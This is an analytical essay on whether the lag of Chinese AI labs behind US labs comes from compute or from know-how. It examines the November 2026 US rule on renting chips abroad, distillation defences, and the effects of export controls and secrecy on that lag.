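Comparing Chinese labs with each other avoids some of these problems. They are all subject to US export controls, hire from the same universities and read the same papers, but their chip supplies differ. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably stockpiled large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer chips to draw on, so they are more exposed to the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad.

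If compute were decisive, the three large companies should lead. Epoch's scores from the first half of the year don't show that. The four Chinese models came out at different times, so the last column adds 14 points a year, the pace of the frontier, to bring each score forward to K3's release date:

| Lab | Chip stock | Model | ECI | ECI adjusted to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Smaller | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 157.3 |
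| Alibaba | Larger | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 155.8 |
| Z.ai | Smaller | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.2 |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | V4 Pro | 149.2 | 152.4 |

Alibaba was ahead of two of the smaller labs and slightly behind the third, Moonshot, but that gap is well within the uncertainty of K3's score.

By late November, Alibaba was clearly ahead on Arena's front-end ranking, where people would be expected to prefer Qwen4 Max to Kimi K3.1 Pro about 60% of the time. But Tencent's Hy4 was slightly below DeepSeek's much cheaper model. On Arena's general ranking, K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and K3.1 Pro were effectively tied, within five points of each other. ByteDance had no language model above them. Its best result was in image generation, where Seedream 5.5 was the highest-ranked Chinese model.

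Xiaomi's rise suggests that know-how spreads quickly within China. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Both scored 54 on an older version of the index, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52 and the leader, GPT-5.5, scored 60. Xiaomi could read the other labs' papers, download their models and hire their staff. It may also have had help from Claude, though Anthropic attributes far fewer exchanges to Xiaomi than to the other labs it accused in September.

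Compute therefore only loosely explains the differences among Chinese labs. Companies with more chips aren't reliably ahead, and Moonshot in particular does better than its size would suggest. This is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it looks, because the large companies also have far more customers to serve. Alibaba's Lin Junyang said that daily demand took up the vast majority of the company's compute, so its research teams may have had little more to work with than Moonshot's. Moonshot may also have rented many chips abroad.

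These comparisons are also weak evidence about the gap with the United States. Even if compute makes little difference among Chinese labs, whose chip supplies may differ by a factor of two or three, a tenfold difference in chip supply could still matter a great deal.

### Effort, price and the small number of labs

All these comparisons use chips or spending as a stand-in for the compute that went into a particular model, which is unknown for nearly every model from 2026. The chip and spending figures also come from different dates than the model results. A lab trains a model for months before releasing it, so the chips in Colossus 2 in November can't explain how Grok did in August.

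The scores also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest. At the lowest setting it scores below K3.1 Pro and three points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 at their highest. The highest setting costs $10.04 per task and the lowest $0.98. A lab with plenty of chips can offer customers answers that use more compute, and its score will be higher even if its training was no better.

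Labs also aim at different prices. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens for V4.1 Flash, while Anthropic charges $4 for Opus 5.5, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek's low score may therefore partly reflect a decision to build a cheap model. Epoch AI suggests that some Chinese labs may be competing for the best performance at a low price rather than the highest score.

Changing the tests can also change how labs compare. In July, Artificial Analysis found that xAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai had all come within ten points of the leader since early June despite very different access to chips, which suggested that chips didn't matter much. In October, Z.ai was 26 points behind, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 12 points on version 5 of the index, compared with 3 on the previous version. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%,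 but it scored no more than 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with private tasks, where Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The earlier convergence may be partly due to tuning, or the new tests may reward abilities that take more compute to train.

Scores from different versions can't be compared directly. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52 in April and V4.1 Flash scored 32 in October, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek's models got worse.

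Finally, only about a dozen labs can be compared, and they differ in money, customers and access to rivals' models as well as in chips and know-how. xAI and Meta attract attention because their results were surprising, so they may not be typical of labs with many chips. The most useful comparison would be with a Chinese lab that had as many chips as Anthropic or OpenAI, but no such lab is known.

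## What happens when access to chips or rival models is cut?

A sudden cut in a lab's chip supply helps isolate the effect of chips, which comparing labs at one moment can't do because the labs differ in so many other ways. A lab that loses chips has the same staff, methods and data the day after the cut as the day before, so if its models then fall further behind, the missing chips are the likely reason. Economists call this a natural experiment. It works best if the cut affects only one input and is unrelated to how well the lab was doing.

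A cut can also measure something that the formula for dividing the lag has to assume, which is how many months of lag a given loss of compute causes. Suppose that losing half its compute puts a lab m months further behind. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 halvings, so it should cause about 3.3 × m months of lag. If the observed lag is seven months, the rest is due to know-how:

| Extra lag from losing half the compute | Lag caused by a tenfold gap | Months of lag from know-how |
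|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3 months | +3.7 |
| 2 months | 6.6 months | +0.4 |
| 2.4 months | 8.1 months | −1.1 |
| 3 months | 10.0 months | −3.0 |

The 2.4-month row is the formula's result if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. So if compute explains the lag, losing half its compute should set a lab back about two months or more. If know-how explains much of the lag, the setback should be nearer one month. Either way, the setback appears only in models trained after the cut. A lab that can't buy new chips would also keep falling behind, by another 5.7 months every year if leading training runs grow fivefold a year and its own runs stay the same size.

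Cutting a lab off from distillation tests how much of its apparent efficiency came from rival models. If training on a rival model's answers had halved the compute the lab needed, losing them would also set it back 2.4 months. This would be a one-time delay, and it should appear sooner because labs use those answers mostly in post-training.

### Why the earlier controls are hard to read

The United States restricted chip exports to China several times before 2026. The first of these controls, dated 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS released further rules on 17 October 2023 to reinforce the first ones.

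Neither round of export rules allows a clean before-and-after comparison, because Chinese labs kept the chips they already had and rented others abroad. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the second round restricted the H800 chips it was trained on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't expressly say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips.

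The 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 was shorter still. The US government began requiring licences for the chip in April and said in July that it would grant them. Three months is less than the usual time between a lab's major models, and the H20 is too slow to be a first choice for training. DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei chips that year may not have resulted from the restriction, because Chinese regulators had been encouraging the company to switch.

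It is hard to see an effect of the October 2023 rules in Epoch's record of the lag. The lag reached its maximum of 14 months in May 2024, but it was already at least seven months when the rules came out, because no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, released in March 2023. After May 2024 the lag shrank, though the rules were still in force. Even if the rules had immediately stopped Chinese training runs from growing, they would have added only 5.7 months to the lag in the first year. Stockpiling, smuggling and renting chips made the real effect smaller, and a single strong model can move the lag by several months, which could hide such an effect.

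### The rule on renting chips abroad

The United States restricted chip rental by Chinese companies in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows it will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies later. BIS will judge each application separately, so how much compute Chinese labs lose will depend on how many licences it grants. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products to show online shoppers.

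The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At V3's utilisation, that many chips would need about five months to repeat V3's training and more than two and a half years to repeat GPT-4's.

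A lab could still rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places, which would be more useful for experiments than for one large run. Under the rule, data centres that share work over a network count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers chips rented through an intermediary and that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers.

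The cut takes effect gradually. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that some chips already on their way on 19 November could still arrive until 21 December. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027. Some labs may therefore have trained on rented chips all winter.

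Other data centres may stop earlier because they are unsure of the law. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered renting, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. Moonshot reacted within days of the announcement by dropping a plan to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

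If China lost all the compute that its companies use remotely, nearly a quarter of its total by the Institute for Progress's estimate, the average lab would fall only about one month further behind at thirtyfold growth. But some labs would lose far more than others, and one that lost four-fifths of its compute would fall 5.7 months further behind. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which would support Dylan Patel's suggestion in July that Moonshot was less short of chips than people assumed.

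### The defences against distillation

At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were making it harder for Chinese labs to distil their models. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaigns it reported in September. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning (the steps that lead to an answer) and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

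These defences have no clear starting date, because a company can block more accounts each week without announcing it. The labs it blocks can also look for other models to distil. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models, so it may have lost the best source of training data while still being able to distil from others.

### What the labs have reported

Most of the evidence about particular labs comes from a Reuters report of late November, published by The Business Times, and from what executives told investors:

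| Lab | Reported effect | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Two anonymous people |
| Z.ai | Defences against distillation were partly responsible, and the rule could delay the model to early 2027 or later | One of those people |
| Moonshot | Major releases would be 12 months or more apart, instead of six, if it lost all overseas compute | One anonymous person |
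| Moonshot | Defences against distillation slowed development | Another anonymous person |
| Tencent | Its next model will probably take longer | Its president, on the record |
| Alibaba | Its shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years | Its chief executive, on the record |

VOA and KIberblick also describe the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, but they rely on the same Reuters report, so they don't confirm it independently. The people who spoke to Reuters may know the labs well, but they may also prefer to blame the United States for problems that have other causes. Executives talking to investors face the same temptation. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, which gives companies another reason to emphasise the harm it does.

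The rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November deadline. The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing rentals could continue for another three months. A model due in November should have been nearly finished by then. The defences against distillation are a more plausible cause. Ordinary engineering problems are too, because GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai had been building on.

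Moonshot's 12-month figure is a forecast of the effect of losing all its overseas compute, which hasn't happened. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due in January 2027. One of the people who spoke to Reuters thought K4 might not come out until about mid-2027. The Business Times also reports that Moonshot doesn't expect chips available in China to make up the shortfall.

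A delay of that kind would exaggerate the effect of losing compute. If Moonshot lost half its chips, it could keep to its schedule by halving the size of its training run, which would add 2.4 months to its lag by the formula. Waiting another six months to finish the full-sized run could add more. Analysts should therefore compare how capable the labs' best models are on fixed dates, and treat release dates as a secondary measure.

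Tencent's warning is the best sourced. In The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*, its president, Martin Lau, says the curbs will affect training and will probably slow the next model in the near term. According to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), he said they affect both rented chips and Tencent's own data centres. Readers can check his forecast against Tencent's earlier pace. 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026) reports that the company had released a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average in 2026.

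Tencent expects little effect on its cloud revenue, because its cloud business mostly runs finished models and can do that on Chinese chips. If the same is true at other Chinese companies, the rule will reduce compute for training much more than for serving customers, which would make it a better test of why Chinese models lag.

Alibaba's response will be harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If that model is late, the reason could be too few chips or Alibaba's inexperience in training on new ones.

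### What GLM-5.4 shows

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, and if training compute is proportional to total size, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.7 to 4. That saving would make up for the loss of well over half of Z.ai's compute. At thirtyfold growth a year, it is equivalent to 3.5 to 4.9 months of lag.

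But training compute depends on active parameters, not total parameters. Z.ai also has an interest in reassuring its shareholders while GLM-5.5 is late. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model, so its release shows that Z.ai can still improve a model it has already trained. It doesn't show that Z.ai can train a new model as large as GLM-5.5 without rented chips or a teacher model.

### Telling the two cuts apart

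The effects of the two losses are hard to tell apart, mainly because the labs lost access to chips and to rival models in the same few months. Losing half its compute would set a lab back by 2.4 months, and so would losing the ability to distill from a rival model, if distillation had halved the compute it needed. If Moonshot's next model is five months further behind than K3 was, Moonshot may have suffered both losses, or it may have lost three-quarters of its compute and still been able to distill as before.

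Timing may help tell the two causes apart. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences against distillation should have an effect sooner, because they disrupt the post-training behind intermediate releases. Limits on renting chips should mainly disrupt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. So an analyst can compare updates like GLM-5.4 with new flagships like GLM-5.5 and K4. If the updates get worse as well, lost distillation is the more likely cause. But reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, so losing chips could weaken the updates too.

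The other approach is to compare labs that lost different things:

| Lab | Chip supply | Accused of distillation? | Main effect to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rented, with a preference for providers abroad | Yes | Both cuts |
| Alibaba | Stockpile, rented chips abroad and its own chips | Yes | Both cuts, plus a change of chip |
| Tencent | Stockpile and rented chips abroad | Not by Anthropic's September report or the US agencies | Loss of rented chips |
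| DeepSeek | Its own Nvidia chips and work with Huawei | Yes | Loss of distillation |
| Z.ai | Nvidia and Huawei chips | Yes | Mostly loss of distillation |

The chip column is approximate. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on data centres abroad more than other Chinese developers do. UA.News' *Tencent warns US chip restrictions may delay next AI model* reports that Tencent used overseas capacity too, so a lab with a stockpile can still be affected by a cutoff. Tencent may also have distilled American models without being accused of it. ByteDance could be the closest to an unaffected lab, since it has a stockpile and appears on neither list of accusations, but an analyst would first need to know how much of its training happens abroad.

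With this information, the change in each lab's lag can be written as:

change in lag = a + b × H + d × T

H is the number of times the lab's compute halved, and T is how much it relied on rivals' models before the defences tightened. The term a covers whatever affects every Chinese lab equally, such as faster progress in the United States. Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. The key value is b, the extra lag from losing half a lab's compute, because it shows which row of the first table applies.

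Suppose two labs relied equally on distillation. One depended on rented chips, lost three-quarters of its compute and went from five months behind to eleven. The other trained on its own stockpile and went from six months behind to eight. The first lab's lag grew by four months more than the second's. Losing three-quarters of compute means halving it twice, so b is two months per halving. A tenfold compute gap is about 3.3 halvings, so it would explain 6.6 months of a seven-month lag.

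Chance could easily produce a result like that. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 corresponds to a lag of three to seven months, or about two months either way. The example uses four such measurements, so if their errors are independent, the difference is uncertain by about four months either way. Averaging four models from each group before the cut and four after it would reduce that margin to about two months. The comparison also assumes that the labs had similar trends before the cut. If Moonshot had already been catching up faster than DeepSeek, its lag could grow less than DeepSeek's for that reason alone.

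These are the most informative results to look for in 2027:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Labs that relied on renting fall well behind the others, mainly in their new flagship models | A shortage of compute |
| Labs accused of distillation soon fall behind, whatever their chip supply, in updates as well as flagships | A shortage of know-how that distillation had hidden |
| Labs that lost a lot of compute keep up on independent tests | A larger role for know-how in the original lag, because compute matters less than the formula assumes |
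| All Chinese labs fall behind by the same amount | Neither, because any shared cause could do this |

The third result would be the easiest to misread, because a lab might keep up by finding other chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has been trying to rent more compute in Europe, where the rule also applies. Hindustan Times mentions Japan and Kazakhstan as possible places for middlemen to rent chips, and says that many Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong could reach mainland China. Enforcement against smuggling is also changing. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. An analyst would need to estimate how much compute each lab lost before concluding that the loss had little effect.

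The comparison will also become less reliable over time. Morningstar analyst Ivan Su, quoted in Hindustan Times, calls stalling "an existential risk" for labs without another source of income. If the worst-affected labs close or stop releasing models, comparing the remaining labs will understate the harm from the cut. Engineers may also leave labs that have no chips for them to use, so by the end of 2027 a lab that lost compute may have lost know-how as well.

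Huawei's chips could make the results clearer or more confusing. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If a lab falls behind while training on Huawei's chips and then recovers without getting more of them, part of its problem was learning to use them. If it recovers only after Huawei delivers many more, it probably had too few chips.

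## What does each explanation imply for export controls and secrecy?

The cause of today's lag and the effect of a new policy on it are separate questions. A shortage of chips might explain the whole lag, but tighter chip controls would still add little to it if smugglers got around them. And American labs could lengthen their lead by keeping their next big discovery secret, even if know-how explains none of the lag today.

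In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei made a case for chip controls that doesn't depend on why DeepSeek's V3 lagged American models. He put V3 seven to ten months behind and guessed that the major American labs had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If methods improve fourfold a year, as he also guessed, and leading training runs grow fivefold, a chip gap of that size explains roughly three to four months of the lag. He still called chip controls the most important factor in whether China would match the United States, because he expected future models to need millions of chips.

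In the formula for dividing the lag, doubling either the compute gap or the know-how gap adds the same number of months:

extra lag = 12 × log 2 / log g

Here g is the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute. Larger changes work in the same way:

| Growth of effective compute per year (g) | Doubling either gap adds | Tripling adds | A tenfold increase adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15× | 3.1 months | 4.9 months | 10.2 months |
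| 30× | 2.4 months | 3.9 months | 8.1 months |
| 80× | 1.9 months | 3.0 months | 6.3 months |

Doubling a gap in compute or know-how adds the same lag whatever the gap's starting size. Widening the compute gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds as much lag as opening a twofold gap in know-how where there was none. To compare policies, an analyst therefore needs to know by what factor each can change a gap, how long the effect lasts and what it costs.

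### How much can chip controls add?

McGuire thinks chips are the right target because they are the only input where the United States has a big advantage. In his view, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. He was responding to the Trump administration's announcement on 8 December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Three million H200s would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia was due to produce in 2026, but they would give China more than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

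We need an estimate of how many chips China already has to convert that into months of lag. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), forecast that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. If an H800 counts as one H100, an H20 as a sixth and a Huawei chip as half, China's chips match about 2 million H100s. Adding three million H200s would multiply that by 2.5 and shorten the lag by 3.2 months at thirtyfold growth. The forecast leaves out smuggled and rented chips. If those make up 45% of China's compute, the factor falls to 1.8 and the reduction in lag to 2.1 months.

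So what McGuire calls a two-to-three-year boost in chip supply would shorten the average lag by only two to three months. The companies that got the chips would gain more than the average. In his example, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each receive 750,000 chips. A company that started with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would then have almost five times as much compute, shortening its lag by 5.5 months.

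Tighter enforcement would have an effect of similar size. If China lost all its smuggled and rented chips, its compute gap would nearly double and the average lag would grow by 2.1 months. One past enforcement failure was even bigger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the chip dies TSMC illicitly made for Huawei gave China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, or half the stock estimated above.

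These one-off changes matter less as the rest of China's supply grows. If that supply doubles every year, a shipment that doubles China's compute today will add only 50% a year from now. The effect of a lasting limit on growth increases over time. If leading American runs grow fivefold a year and Chinese runs only twofold, the lag grows by 3.2 months every year. CSIS's case for controls rests mainly on this growing effect. It argues that controls matter more as training a single frontier model comes to require millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

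CSIS also explains how China could get around the controls until then. A country with fewer chips can put more of them in one lab, and only one Chinese lab has to match the frontier. If four equal labs pooled their chips, the combined lab would gain 4.9 months, more than twice what China would lose if the United States stopped all smuggling and renting. But pooling would mean overriding competing companies.

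RAND also argues that controls limit a country's total capacity more than its best model. A lab that loses half its chips can protect its flagship training run by cutting experiments and serving fewer customers. RAND's forecast that China would match American models in 2025 was wrong on the broad indices, but this argument still holds, so the lag understates how much controls harm China.

Cutting the follower's compute also slows its gains in know-how, because it can run fewer experiments. In the earlier two-year example, having a tenth of the leader's compute made the follower's efficiency double half as often. If smaller cuts work in the same way, halving the follower's compute again would slow its improvement by about a fifth. That would add 0.6 months of lag every year on top of the initial 2.4, for a total of 4.2 months after three years. Fast copying would remove most of the lag added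 each year. Chip controls and secrecy therefore strengthen each other, because secrecy keeps the follower from copying what it lacks the compute to discover.

### Do controls speed up China's own chips?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who supports export controls, told a congressional committee that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He points out that the controls pushed the Chinese government to make self-sufficiency a priority and pushed AI labs to work with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

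Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, replies that China began its main chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites McGuire's forecast that Huawei's output will shrink as a share of Nvidia's.

Neither fact settles whether the controls increased China's own chip production. Huawei's share can fall while its output grows, and China could have had a chip programme anyway but funded it less generously. The controls would backfire only if they led China to add more computing power than they took away. If they took away 45% of China's compute, the remaining supply would have to be 82% larger than it would have been without them to make up the loss. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have made without controls, so there is no good estimate of how much they increased production. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment also limit any increase,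 since Chan himself calls manufacturing capacity China's main bottleneck.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Controls lengthen the lag now, while any boost they give Chinese chipmaking comes later. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and on that schedule the boost hardly matters. For someone who expects such AI in the late 2030s, the boost Chan worries about could outweigh everything that controls achieve in the meantime.

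### How much can secrecy add?

The best-known argument for secrecy comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he guessed that chip controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold, while protecting algorithmic secrets could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute. At thirtyfold growth a year, that is a lag of 3.9 months from chip controls and 8 to 16 months from secrecy. He argued that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances and were developing the methods that would matter most once they ran out of internet text to train on.

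His range is probably too high. He estimated that efficiency grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold, with some further gains on top. At 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold one takes four. American labs would have to keep all their discoveries secret for that long, and Chinese labs would have to make none of the same discoveries independently. Reinforcement learning was one of the methods he had in mind, and DeepSeek published R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

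A secret is valuable only while it stays secret and useful. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call this period the secret's shelf life and say it can last from weeks to years. A method that doubles efficiency adds 2.4 months to the lag while only the leader has it. If the follower finds it after six months, the average addition to the lag over two years is 0.6 months.

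Leaders keep finding new methods, though, so the value of secrecy depends on how much it delays copying in general. If the leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year, each extra month of delay adds at most about half a month of lag:

| Delay before the follower can use a new method | Largest know-how gap | Months of lag from know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6× | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 2.4× | 3.2 |
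| 12 months | 6× | 6.3 |
| 15 months | 10× | 8.1 |
| 31 months | 100× | 16.2 |

If new methods took a year to reach Chinese labs instead of three months, the labs' lag would grow by 4.7 months, more than it would from ending all chip smuggling and renting. But if Chinese labs rediscover most methods within a few months, even perfect secrecy can't extend the delay to a year.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the delay will get longer. The methods he worried about in 2024 were easy to spot from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the reasoning model as an example of an idea competitors can notice and reverse-engineer. Other methods, such as a subtle change to the training process, leave no visible trace, and more of the leaders' work may now be of that kind. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5%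 in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026.

That shift also makes a stolen method less useful without chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it.

### What can secrecy protect?

Labs can keep written methods, such as code and design documents, on secure systems and limit who sees them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two are ordinary good practice and cost little. The highest two are meant to stop state intelligence agencies and would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Their report draws on the judgement of 20 experts and doesn't estimate how long each level would delay a competitor.

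Valuable methods can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism behind the transformer was so simple that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Trained model weights are much larger files, but stealing them closes the gap at once because the thief gets a finished model. A stolen method takes longer to use but can improve every later model.

Model outputs are harder to protect because paying customers have to see them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that distillation gets around the security companies have built to protect their weights. It also warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer's model. American companies would therefore have to stop nearly all Chinese labs from distilling their models.

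The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced in April 2026 that they would share information about these campaigns. Just Security argues that the companies' technical defences have not been enough and that the government has to act. A lab could also keep its best model to itself or limit it to selected customers, as Epoch AI notes, but it would lose revenue. Doing so could restore the 2.4 to 4.9 months of lag that distillation removes if it gives a two- to fourfold saving.

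Know-how that people carry in their heads stays secret mainly if those people stay where they are. The United States is doing well by that measure. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at one in 2025. She says Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. But Chinese-origin researchers also made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so vetting that made many of them feel unwelcome could send more know-how to China than it kept in the United States.

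It is unclear how much American know-how reaches China through theft. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American AI companies are vulnerable to hacking and to insiders, but also that Chinese researchers are innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) takes the threat of espionage seriously, even though its author has often criticised excessive government secrecy. Neither source estimates how many months leaks save Chinese labs.

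Secrecy also slows the leader down. Aschenbrenner thinks a 10% slowdown in algorithmic progress would be worth accepting to avoid losing the whole advantage. At sixfold growth in efficiency, a 10% slowdown sets the leader back about 0.6 months a year. A follower that mostly copies would slow down too, so the lag would hardly change, but one that makes its own discoveries would catch up by that amount every year. Strict secrecy could easily slow progress by more than 10%, since researchers learn a lot from people outside their own team.

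Universities also lose out. Chan says that American companies now share less of their latest findings, and academic researchers lack the compute to do comparable work. Anthropic's paper says that Chinese labs already seem to be keeping their best models closed, and if they stopped publishing their methods too, American labs would lose a source of ideas.

### Could both policies together produce a lead of one to two years?

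Anthropic argues that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The same arithmetic gives a rough check, starting from the long-run average lag of seven months and thirtyfold growth:

| Change | Added lag | Total lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 7 months |
| China loses all smuggled and rented chips | 2.1 months | 9.1 months |
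| Distillation ends | 2.4 to 4.9 months | 11.5 to 14 months |
| For two years, Chinese runs grow twofold a year and American runs fivefold | 6.5 months | 18 to 20.5 months |

The lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible if both policies work almost perfectly. The upper end would need something more, such as a growing gap in know-how. If the first two changes had only half their effect, the lag would be 9 to 10.5 months before counting any difference in growth. The November 2026 rule on renting chips has begun to test part of this. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from both policies.

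### How long a lead is long enough?

Qian questions whether a longer lead would achieve its purpose. In September 2026 Amodei argued that American companies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. On that view, the United States could spend every extra month of lead on safety. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She worries that no lead will ever feel large enough, and that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. She thinks this anxiety comes largely from Chinese advantages in areas such as electricity and data that matter little at the frontier.

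Among supporters of a longer lead, Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner thinks one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but that one to two months would mean a race with no room for it. Neither works out how much time the safety work would take, so Qian's question remains open.

Using a lead to slow down for safety also conflicts with using it to get further ahead. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei suggested that the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. A lab that slows down for safety gives up some of that advantage, so a longer lead makes AI development safer only if the leader is willing to slow down.

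Others doubt that the lag between the best models is the right thing to measure. RAND argues that with ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many "AI employees", even if Chinese models were just as good. Chip controls would then be worthwhile even if they didn't lengthen the lag, while secrecy about training methods would help much less. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American policy focuses too much on chips, cloud computing and models, while China concentrates on getting cheap, nearly frontier models into wide use. If wide use matters most, a few more months of lead would do little for the United States.

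### Which findings would favour which policy?

| Finding | Policy it would favour |
|---|---|
| Labs that lose rented chips fall well behind, and Chinese-made chips don't replace them | Chip controls, with more money for enforcement |
| Having fewer chips also slows Chinese labs' discovery of new methods | Chip controls that stay in place for years, combined with secrecy |
| Controls lead China to make more computing power than they take away | Looser or more selective chip controls |
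| Labs accused of distillation fall behind once American companies block them | Limits on access to models, and information-sharing between American labs |
| Chinese labs take a year or more to work out new methods without leaks | Strong security for code and documents, even if it slows research |
| Chinese labs rediscover most methods within a few months | Basic security only |
| Know-how spreads mainly when people change jobs | Pay, visas and working conditions that keep researchers in the United States |
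| American labs don't use a longer lead to slow down or test more | Direct rules or agreements on the pace of development |
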